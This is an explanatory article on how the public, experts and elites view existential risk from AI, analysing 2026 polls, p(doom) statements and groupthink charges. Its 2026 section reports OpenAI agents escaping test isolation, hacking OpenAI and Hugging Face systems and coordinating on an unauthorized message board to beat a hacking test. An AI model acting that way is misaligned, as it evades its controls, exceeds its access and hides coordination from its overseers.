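# Public and Elite Opinion on Existential Risk from AI, and the Charge of Groupthink

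## What the polls ask about and what the critics allege

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects or of its control over them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this sense in 2002. Writers have since applied it to asteroids, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and increasingly to artificial intelligence. The worry about AI is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. These machines would outdo people in nearly every kind of thinking (superintelligence) and pursue goals that their makers did not intend and could no longer correct. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the effort to prevent this.

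Whether AI poses an existential risk is a separate question from who believes it does, how firmly and why. Evidence on the second question comes from opinion polls, surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, and public statements by politicians and executives. Much of it dates from after May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. People disagree about how much this evidence is worth, because critics say that those who sound the alarm are repeating one another or selling something.

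### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

The definition covers human extinction and permanent disempowerment. In the second outcome, people survive, perhaps even in comfort, but AI systems hold the power to decide humanity's future and nobody can take it back. The definition excludes any catastrophe from which the survivors can recover, however terrible it is. The organisers of one large forecasting tournament in 2022 set the threshold for a "catastrophe" at the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean about 800 million people, but even that would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt.

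Survey designers often blur these distinctions. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, respondents give a single probability for either extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, so readers can't tell how much of the figure reflects extinction alone. Polls of the public are even more ambiguous, because someone who calls AI a "threat to humanity" may be picturing extinction, a wave of cyberattacks or mass unemployment.

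Blurring these terms can raise the probability a person reports without any change in what they believe. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent person's probability for existential catastrophe must be at least as high as their probability for extinction. If "catastrophe" also includes large but recoverable disasters, its probability must be at least as high as that for existential catastrophe.

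### How the dispute reached the general public in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran with reduced safeguards, behind controls meant to cut them off from the internet. They got past the controls, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how they broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) had attacked Hugging Face over six days. Earlier accounts had described one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents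 attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to work out how to get past the hacking test.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, a rival to OpenAI that was founded by former OpenAI employees and presents itself as the more careful company. He had spent three years, most of them at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". International Business Times quotes the thread at length in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Parmy Olson reported in her Bloomberg Opinion column, *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*,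 that the thread had nearly 150 million views.

Coxon's most famous sentence is a claim about what a group of people believe, so a survey of that group could in principle confirm or refute it. He qualified it in the same thread, writing that he thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, people in the industry are more afraid than their public statements suggest, the opposite of what one would expect if the fear were a sales pitch. But this is one man's account of private conversations, and outsiders cannot check it.

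The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Both men were talking about future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models carried no risk of extinction, and Hubinger called the risk from them low. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that the 10% was Hubinger's own view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

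On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He granted that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That catastrophe would be recoverable and far less severe than the outcome Hubinger put a number on, though Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing.

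His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access inside each leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the call, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. President Trump, however, told a technology conference that the whole thing was a hoax, speaking through the phone of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Free Press Journal.

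*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the speaker of the New York City Council had asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October. On 18 November, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and ended its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion. Coxon spent that day outside the company's headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. He told the news agency AFP that it was "insane" for profit-making companies to be building the technology (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard, 2026).

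On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for legislation. One was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build the next. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives the reply of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control and had a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. By December, people in Washington who feared the technology were arguing with each other about the remedy, as well as with people who did not fear it.

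### What a p(doom) says

Hubinger's figure is what people in the field call, half in jest, a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often things went badly. The number means very little unless the outcome is defined and a date is given.

Hubinger gave both an outcome, the death of all humans, and a time frame of ten years. The Free Press Journal, relaying another outlet, reported that an unnamed employee of a leading AI company, almost certainly Hubinger, had put the odds of AI causing "catastrophic harm" above 10%. This version replaces extinction with harm and omits the time frame. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) contains a subtler mistake. A 10% chance that AI *could*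 kill everyone might mean a 10% chance that an AI capable of doing so will exist. Hubinger's post is most naturally read as the much stronger claim that there is a 10% chance AI *will* kill everyone.

An estimate of the risk depends heavily on the date it runs to. If the risk were the same every year and the chance over ten years were 10%, the chance over *t* years would be 1 − 0.9^(*t*/10). That is about 1% for a single year, between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030, and about 54% by 2100. Few people in this debate think the risk is spread so evenly; most would put it around the arrival of some particular kind of system. Still, someone could express the same belief as "4%" or "54%" depending on a date they may never mention.

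Coxon's statements are harder to interpret than Hubinger's. On X, the outcome he described was everyone's death by the end of the decade. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027, and AFP that "highly dangerous" systems could exist by then. Loss of control, dangerous systems and extinction are different events, and he gave no probability for any of them, so any p(doom) attributed to him on this basis would be a guess.

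Even when a poll question specifies a date, the probability of disaster depends on what people do in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster", and says that with the right choices the risks can become very small. One person might say 30% on the assumption that companies go on racing, and another 3% on the assumption that governments step in, even if the two agree about everything except politics. A questionnaire that asks only for a number doesn't record these assumptions.

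### Whose opinions

Pollsters use "the public" to mean a country's adult population, most of whom have no special knowledge of AI. Experts are AI researchers, in universities or in companies. Elites are people with unusual power over decisions: politicians, officials, executives and leading commentators. The AI risk community consists of the researchers, funders, writers and organisations who treat existential risk from AI as a priority. These groups overlap. Hubinger is both an expert and a member of the AI risk community, while Amodei trained as a scientist and has the power of an executive. Anyone who cites "the experts" and "the safety community" as separate sources may be counting some of the same people twice.

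Many members of the AI risk community have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. It first focused on global poverty, and many of its thinkers later turned to dangers that could destroy humanity's future. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes some of these ties. Holden Karnofsky founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds work on AI and biosecurity. He now works at Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded with her brother Dario. The movement's most notorious supporter is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who is serving 25 years for fraud.

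The rationalist movement shares members, money and many friendships with effective altruism, so journalists often merge the two. It grew up around LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better, and its members were worrying about AI long before most computer scientists were. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. Texas Public Radio lists him as an effective altruist, but he belongs to the rationalist movement. Some prominent people who warn of the risk came from neither movement. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, made his name in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and worked at Google.

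### The charges

The charge of groupthink is that believers in the risk agree because they belong to the same social circles, not because each has weighed the evidence independently. Olson comes close to making this charge when she traces Anthropic's roots to "insular" safety communities, whose members discuss matter-of-factly what sounds to outsiders like science fiction. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, is harsher. In an essay that The Free Press Journal summarises, he argues that effective altruism is the ideology behind an unfounded panic and that its adherents want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

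Some critics accuse those who warn of the risk of self-interest, alleging that they gain money, influence or rules that hold back their rivals. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan column, alleges that the regulation proposed by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rely on a network of institutions tied to the company, its investors and effective altruism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) makes a more careful case. He is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow and was heading for a stock-market flotation. The accusation fits some people less well than others. Coxon, for example, left Anthropic before his shares had fully vested.

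Critics often treat groupthink and self-interest as one charge, but a person influenced by groupthink sincerely believes the warnings, while a person who talks up extinction to impress investors may not. Olson combines the two by describing Anthropic's leaders as swept up in both ideological and commercial commitments. This is possible, since people find it easy to believe what is profitable for them. But it is a claim about how the leaders formed their beliefs, which a list of shareholdings cannot establish. People who are not worried about extinction also have interests and social circles. Huang, who opposes a slowdown, sells the chips that most AI companies use, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz co-founded a political fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation.

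The remaining charge is that fear of extinction by AI is a fringe belief, and that survey-makers have exaggerated its support with leading questions and unrepresentative samples. This is the easiest of the three charges to check, because it depends on how many people hold the belief, how strongly they hold it, and which question they were asked.

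## What national polls find

National polls are one test of whether fear of extinction by AI is a fringe belief. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI at least six times between mid-September and mid-October 2026, including five times within three weeks of Coxon's resignation. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample size. The London firm Public First had polled Americans for Politico earlier in September, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos included extinction in a list of possible risks in their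 poll, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reprints ABC's account.

Other pollsters asked about harm in general, or about how fast AI is developing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey by YouGov, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports on one by Reuters and Ipsos, and TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports on one by the Pew Research Center. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Two older surveys are useful for comparison: one that YouGov ran in April 2023, and one for the magazine The Argument, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

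| Fieldwork | Pollster and source | US sample | Question (paraphrased, except in quotation marks) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | 1,000 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 18% very, 28% somewhat |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
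| 13–15 Sept 2026 | Public First for Politico, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| 16–18 Sept 2026 | YouGov for CBS, in CBS News | 2,051 adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| To 20 Sept 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 1,277 adults | What impact is AI having on society? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
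| 24–27 Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| 24–28 Sept 2026 | AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| 9–13 Oct 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 2,545 adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |
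| 2026 | Pew, in TechRadar | Adults | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | Over half more concerned |

### How many people fear extinction

Five of these surveys asked about the end of humanity, and their headline figures run from 27% to 73%. Much of the spread comes from how worried a respondent had to be to count toward the figure. The 73% includes people who feel only some unease about human survival, while the 27% is closer to a count of people who expect humanity to end. Hubinger, whose estimate is more than 10%, could consistently tell Quinnipiac that he was very concerned, Politico that the risk was significant, and The Argument that extinction was not likely.

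The share of people choosing the strongest answers varies much less between polls. In the four surveys from 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned, 37% called the risk significant or destruction almost certain, 33% saw a high risk, and 27% thought extinction likely. Far fewer people deny the risk outright. In Politico's survey, 15% called the risk very small and 7% saw none, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying the news agency TASS.

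The October survey is the hardest of the five to dismiss. Ipsos drew its respondents from a probability-based panel, which recruits members by random sampling instead of taking volunteers. The questionnaire also presented extinction as one item on a list, without singling it out. A third of adults still rated the risk as high, far too many to call the view fringe. But extinction came last among the dangers that The Pulse of NH lists. More respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and widening economic inequality (54%).

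In 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI ranked fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned about it. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first at 66%, followed by a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). An alien invasion came last at 25%. Few of those people can have been seriously worried about aliens, so people will express a fair amount of concern about almost anything when asked this type of question. In the same survey, 18% thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within ten years from any cause, which makes it less surprising that 17% in Politico's poll called AI's destruction of humanity "almost certain". Taken literally, that 17% are far more pessimistic than Hubinger, but some of them were probably expressing dread or distrust of the technology more than a probability.

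People who fear for human survival do not all have the same danger in mind. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 73% includes both people who picture a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and people who picture a machine nobody can switch off. The AI risk community worries about both, but its most distinctive argument concerns misaligned systems, and the 73% does not measure how many people accept that argument.

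### Whether the events of 2026 changed minds

Only one question about extinction has been asked over any length of time. In early April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics complained that the preceding questions, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", had primed people to worry. YouGov moved or removed those questions, let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, and got 46% again. The figure reportedly fell to 37% in March 2025 and rose to 43% later that year. All these polls predate the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed.

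YouGov's 18% "very concerned" in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 38% in September 2026 are not comparable, so they don't show that serious fear doubled. YouGov asked about AI *causing* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems could *potentially threaten* survival, which is easier to agree to. The two firms also find their respondents in different ways.

A fair test needs the same pollster to ask the same thing before and after. Quinnipiac did this with a question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, gives the March result as 55% for more harm, from 1,397 adults with a margin of error of 3.3 points. In late September it was 53%, with a margin of 3.5. The margin on the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins:

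√(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8 points

A fall of two points is well within that margin. Reuters and Ipsos found a small change in the opposite direction, with the share who think AI is having a negative impact on society rising from 36% in August to 39% in September. The Straits Times calls this the highest reading since the question was first asked in March. But each poll has a margin of about three points, which gives the difference between them a margin of about 4.2 points, so this rise could also be noise. The August poll came after the July attack and can't serve as a baseline for it, so the Reuters figures can be used at most to test the effect of the September warnings.

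A third pair of polls shows no sign of a surge in alarm. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* reports a YouGov survey for The Economist, from May, in which 71% thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov put the figure at 63% on 25–27 July, at the end of the month of the attack. The wording may have changed between the two polls, so the drop itself is doubtful.

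Americans already leaned negative in April 2025, when Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found 44% expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life and 38% expecting more good than harm. By March 2026 the share expecting more harm had risen to 55%, an increase more than twice what sampling error would readily explain. Over the same eleven months, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* likewise reports that more Americans than in past years think AI does more harm than good, even as more of them call themselves knowledgeable about it.

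None of these repeated questions mentions extinction. A break-in at an AI company doesn't change most people's daily lives, so a person could be more afraid for 2035 after reading the September headlines and still give Quinnipiac the same answer as in March. Polls of this size would also miss a shift of three or four points. They do rule out a large swing in either direction in general attitudes to AI, even though 69% of Reuters' respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

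### Alarm without priority

In The Argument's survey, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely therefore considered at least two other issues more important.

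If 2% of voters both put AI near the top and expected extinction, they made up about a third of those who put AI near the top. That is not much more than the 27% of all voters who expected extinction. The estimate is rough, because the 2% is rounded and represents only about 60 people. But it suggests that fear of extinction was not what made AI a priority for these voters, and that they often had other concerns in mind.

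Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. Jain compares it to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular but gave little idea of how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. On this account, the 27% reflects latent alarm that a crisis could bring out. Yank-Jacobs worried aloud that it would take a crisis to do so.

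A less flattering explanation is that many of the 27% don't hold a lasting belief that extinction is likely. They may never have considered the question until a pollster asked, and "likely" sounded about right. We wouldn't expect a belief formed on the spot to influence their other views, including how they rank issues. Timing matters too, since a voter who expects extinction in two hundred years has good reason to put rent or healthcare first, and Jain reports the result without a date.

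People can also believe AI is dangerous and think that voting won't help. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who brought up the *Terminator* films when the Associated Press interviewed him about AI and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voters can't easily reward the better party on an issue if neither looks competent, and in the AP-NORC survey 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

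In Quinnipiac's September survey, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to back a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because the question measured which side voters take without making them weigh guardrails against taxes, immigration or the price of petrol, as real elections do. The Argument's top-two question is a better measure of how much voters care about the issue, though only as of early June, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

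The 6% may well be out of date. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reported that by late October AI and data centres had become important subjects in the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan, and that some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the Trump administration's policy. But the dispute over data centres is mostly about electricity, water and noise, so AI can become a higher priority for voters without extinction risk becoming one.

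### Party, age, sex and education

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, though the size of the gap depends on the question. In the October survey, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, against 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. In Politico's survey, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group in the Politico survey thought this almost certain. Most of the difference came from the next answer down, a significant risk, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

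The gap between the parties may have grown during 2026. In July, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, a difference of 12 points. By late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%, a difference of 22 points. Trump called the warnings a hoax between the two polls, and Republicans who trust him might have adjusted their answers. But the two firms asked different questions, and samples of each party's supporters are small, so chance or method could account for much of the change. The parties hardly differ on what the government should aim for. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority, and Labow describes the shares among Democrats and Republicans as similar.

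In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Part of this difference has nothing to do with AI, since YouGov found almost the same gap (62% against 29%) when it asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause. Younger adults were also more worried than older ones about asteroids, but not about nuclear weapons or world war.

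By 2026 young people had become gloomier about AI in general. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55%, while the share who are more excited fell from 25% to 11%. In the October survey, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Polls conflict on which age group worries more about the speed of AI. AP-NORC found under-30s more worried about the pace than people over 60, but Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that voters aged 65 and over more often said things were moving too fast. Fox asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, and AP-NORC asked all adults about its *development*, so older people in the two polls may have been judging different things.

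In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Users may have been younger, which could explain some of the gap, but the result still counts against the view that the fear comes from unfamiliarity with AI tools.

The published figures on sex, education and income mostly concern AI in general. Women were more likely than men to tell Fox that AI was moving too fast. In an April 2026 survey described by Fox News (2026), 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, one of the survey's higher figures. The divide by income was starker in Quinnipiac's 2025 survey, where 60% of people in households earning more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do them more good than harm, compared with 38% of all adults. Richer people have more ways to profit from AI and perhaps less to fear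 from it at work, so their answers may be a poor guide to how they judge the odds of extinction.

### Other countries

Politico's survey also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with 12,407 respondents in all. 72news.ru reports that 50.8% of respondents in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany see a danger from AI. That label is almost certainly wrong, because 63% of the American sample saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The figures are best read as support for pausing AI development, which 48% of the American sample wanted. For Spain, the site gives only the share who wanted development to continue, 39.8%, and it describes the Spanish as the least fearful of the six nationalities.

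On that reading, Americans support a pause about as much as Britons and Canadians do. With roughly 2,000 people per country, a difference of about three points between two countries is at the edge of what chance could produce, so Britain and Canada may or may not be slightly keener on a pause than the United States. Support evidently doesn't depend on living near the leading AI companies or the year's dramatic events, since most of both were in the United States.

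All six countries in Politico's survey are rich Western democracies, and three are in the European Union. Their answers don't show what people think in China, the only serious rival to the United States in AI, or in India, Africa and Latin America, where most of humanity lives. The survey therefore cannot settle whether the fear of extinction by AI is mainly a Western worry.

### Support for slowing down, and the reasons behind it

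Far more Americans favor slowing AI development than oppose it, though the margin depends on the options a poll offers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. A CBS poll also found more support for slowing development than for stopping it.

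Support was lowest in Politico's survey, which asked people to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for its benefits. Overall, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Among Harris voters, 58% chose the pause, while 44% of Trump voters did. The Blaze's breakdown also shows that 22% of all respondents didn't know, compared with 13% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters, so people who had backed neither candidate must have been undecided far more often. Many of them probably don't follow politics, and their views on AI may be the easiest to change.

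This caution predates the events of 2026. In April 2023, soon after an open letter from technology leaders called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, YouGov found that between 57% and 61% supported a pause, depending on the wording. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at keeping the country ahead of rivals such as China. In September 2026 Quinnipiac put a similar choice to adults, and 81% thought safety mattered more than leading in innovation (*Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, International Business Times, 2026). Since about four-fifths of voters already favoured caution before the attack on Hugging Face, few people remained who could be won over by the summer's news.

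Campaigners who want AI slowed to prevent extinction often cite figures like these, but fear of extinction can't explain all of the support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted AI stopped or slowed and only 38% were very concerned about human survival, so at least half of those who wanted AI stopped or slowed were no more than somewhat concerned. In Politico's survey, by the same arithmetic, at least a fifth of those who wanted a pause rated the risk to humanity as moderate or lower, or had no view of it.

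Pessimism about AI may come from fear of losing jobs rather than fear of extinction. Twice as many people see a high risk of mass job losses as see a high risk of extinction, and in Pew's surveys the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. CBS News comes closest to testing this directly, reporting that pessimism about AI is linked to fear for jobs and not closely to age or party. However, people who fear for their jobs may also be the ones who fear extinction. Party differences don't help separate the two fears, because the gap is similar for both. Among workers, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, an 18-point gap, compared with 16 points on extinction.

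Fear for jobs doesn't reliably lead to support for restrictions, either. The Argument's respondents opposed a ban on automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. This fits Jain's view that a danger has to come close before it changes what people want from government. It also suggests that worry about work alone is unlikely to produce majorities for slowing the whole field.

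To separate the motives, a pollster would have to publish each respondent's answers on extinction, jobs and a slowdown, and test whether fear of extinction or fear of job loss better predicts support for slowing when the other is held constant. National totals don't show how individuals' answers are related, and many people would probably give both reasons anyway. Theusch, the truck driver who thought of the *Terminator*, told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing his job to a line of self-driving trucks on Interstate 35.

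## How wording, format and information change the answers

People are much more likely to say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival than to name it as the most likely cause of human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found 46% concerned. In the same month Rethink Priorities, a think tank that publishes its polls on a forum for effective altruists, gave 2,444 US adults a list of possible causes of extinction and asked which was the most likely. About 4% chose AI, and 42% chose nuclear war. By September 2026, Quinnipiac found 73% of American adults concerned, but the surveys asking for the most likely cause are older, so some of the difference between their results and Quinnipiac's could reflect a change in opinion.

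### Four ways to ask about extinction

| Format | Survey | Question (paraphrased) | Answer for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one threat | YouGov, US, April 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Choosing from a list | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Which of these is most likely to cause human extinction? | 4% chose it |
| Naming threats unprompted | Rethink Priorities, Britain, July–August 2024 | Which three things are most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years? | 9% named it |
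| Giving a number | Rethink Priorities, US, June 2023 | What is the percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100? | Median 15% |

The word "concerned" explains much of the gap between the first two rows. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, people could read YouGov's question as asking how probable extinction by AI is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Nearly everyone thinks extinction would be bad. But when Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives, 72% said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. A rating scale also lets people say they are very concerned about everything at once, because they can give AI a high score without lowering their score for nuclear war. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) call the resulting high scores "top-box inflation" in *From Catastrophic to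 Concrete*.

Choosing from a list has the opposite fault, because it records only the risk each person ranks highest. Someone who gives nuclear war a 12% chance of ending humanity and AI a 10% chance is counted only under nuclear war, just like someone who chooses nuclear war and thinks AI is harmless. In the same survey, 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. Only 4% chose AI from the list, so at least 18% of respondents thought this but chose something else.

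The time frame in a question also affects the answers. When YouGov asked about extinction by AI without setting a time frame, 44% called it very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities got 22% for the next 50 years and 9% for the next ten. The two organisations offered different answer options, which may explain part of the drop from 44% to 22%, but Rethink Priorities' two questions differed only in their time frame.

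Lists can also prompt answers that people wouldn't have thought of themselves. In the British survey, Rethink Priorities had 1,452 adults write down their own three answers. Of these adults, 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 25% asteroids and other cosmic events, and 9% AI, just behind natural disasters. In 2023, YouGov had let Britons pick up to three threats from a list, and 17% had picked AI. Most of YouGov's respondents seem to have picked two, while nearly all of the later group wrote down three, which gave every threat a better chance of a mention. Climate change rose from 38% to 58%, but AI fell. Perhaps many people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, or they do think of it but are afraid it will look silly.

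There is weak evidence that some people are embarrassed to admit they believe AI could cause extinction. In April 2023 the think tank also asked Americans how many other Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who said they thought so themselves. People may attribute to others a belief they don't want to admit, or they may be bad at guessing what others think.

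### The trouble with small probabilities

Asking for a number avoids the vagueness of words like "concerned" and "likely", but the result can depend on how the answers are summarised. When Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults in June 2023 for the percentage chance of extinction from AI, the average answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. Because a minority of very high answers pulls up the average, it would be badly misleading, though true, to say that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction.

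The median also depends on how people have to write the number down. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, gives the results. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning in front of them, it was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second:

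0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

The institute changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so nobody can tell which mattered more. People rarely come across percentages below one, and someone who means "almost certainly not" may write 1% or 5% because it feels tiny. But 1 in 20 looks enormous next to the odds of a lightning strike. One of the institute's researchers replied to the post that this problem is specific to measuring low probabilities and isn't an ordinary wording effect. That seems right, but most people give a low probability, so the problem remains for anyone who wants to know the public's p(doom).

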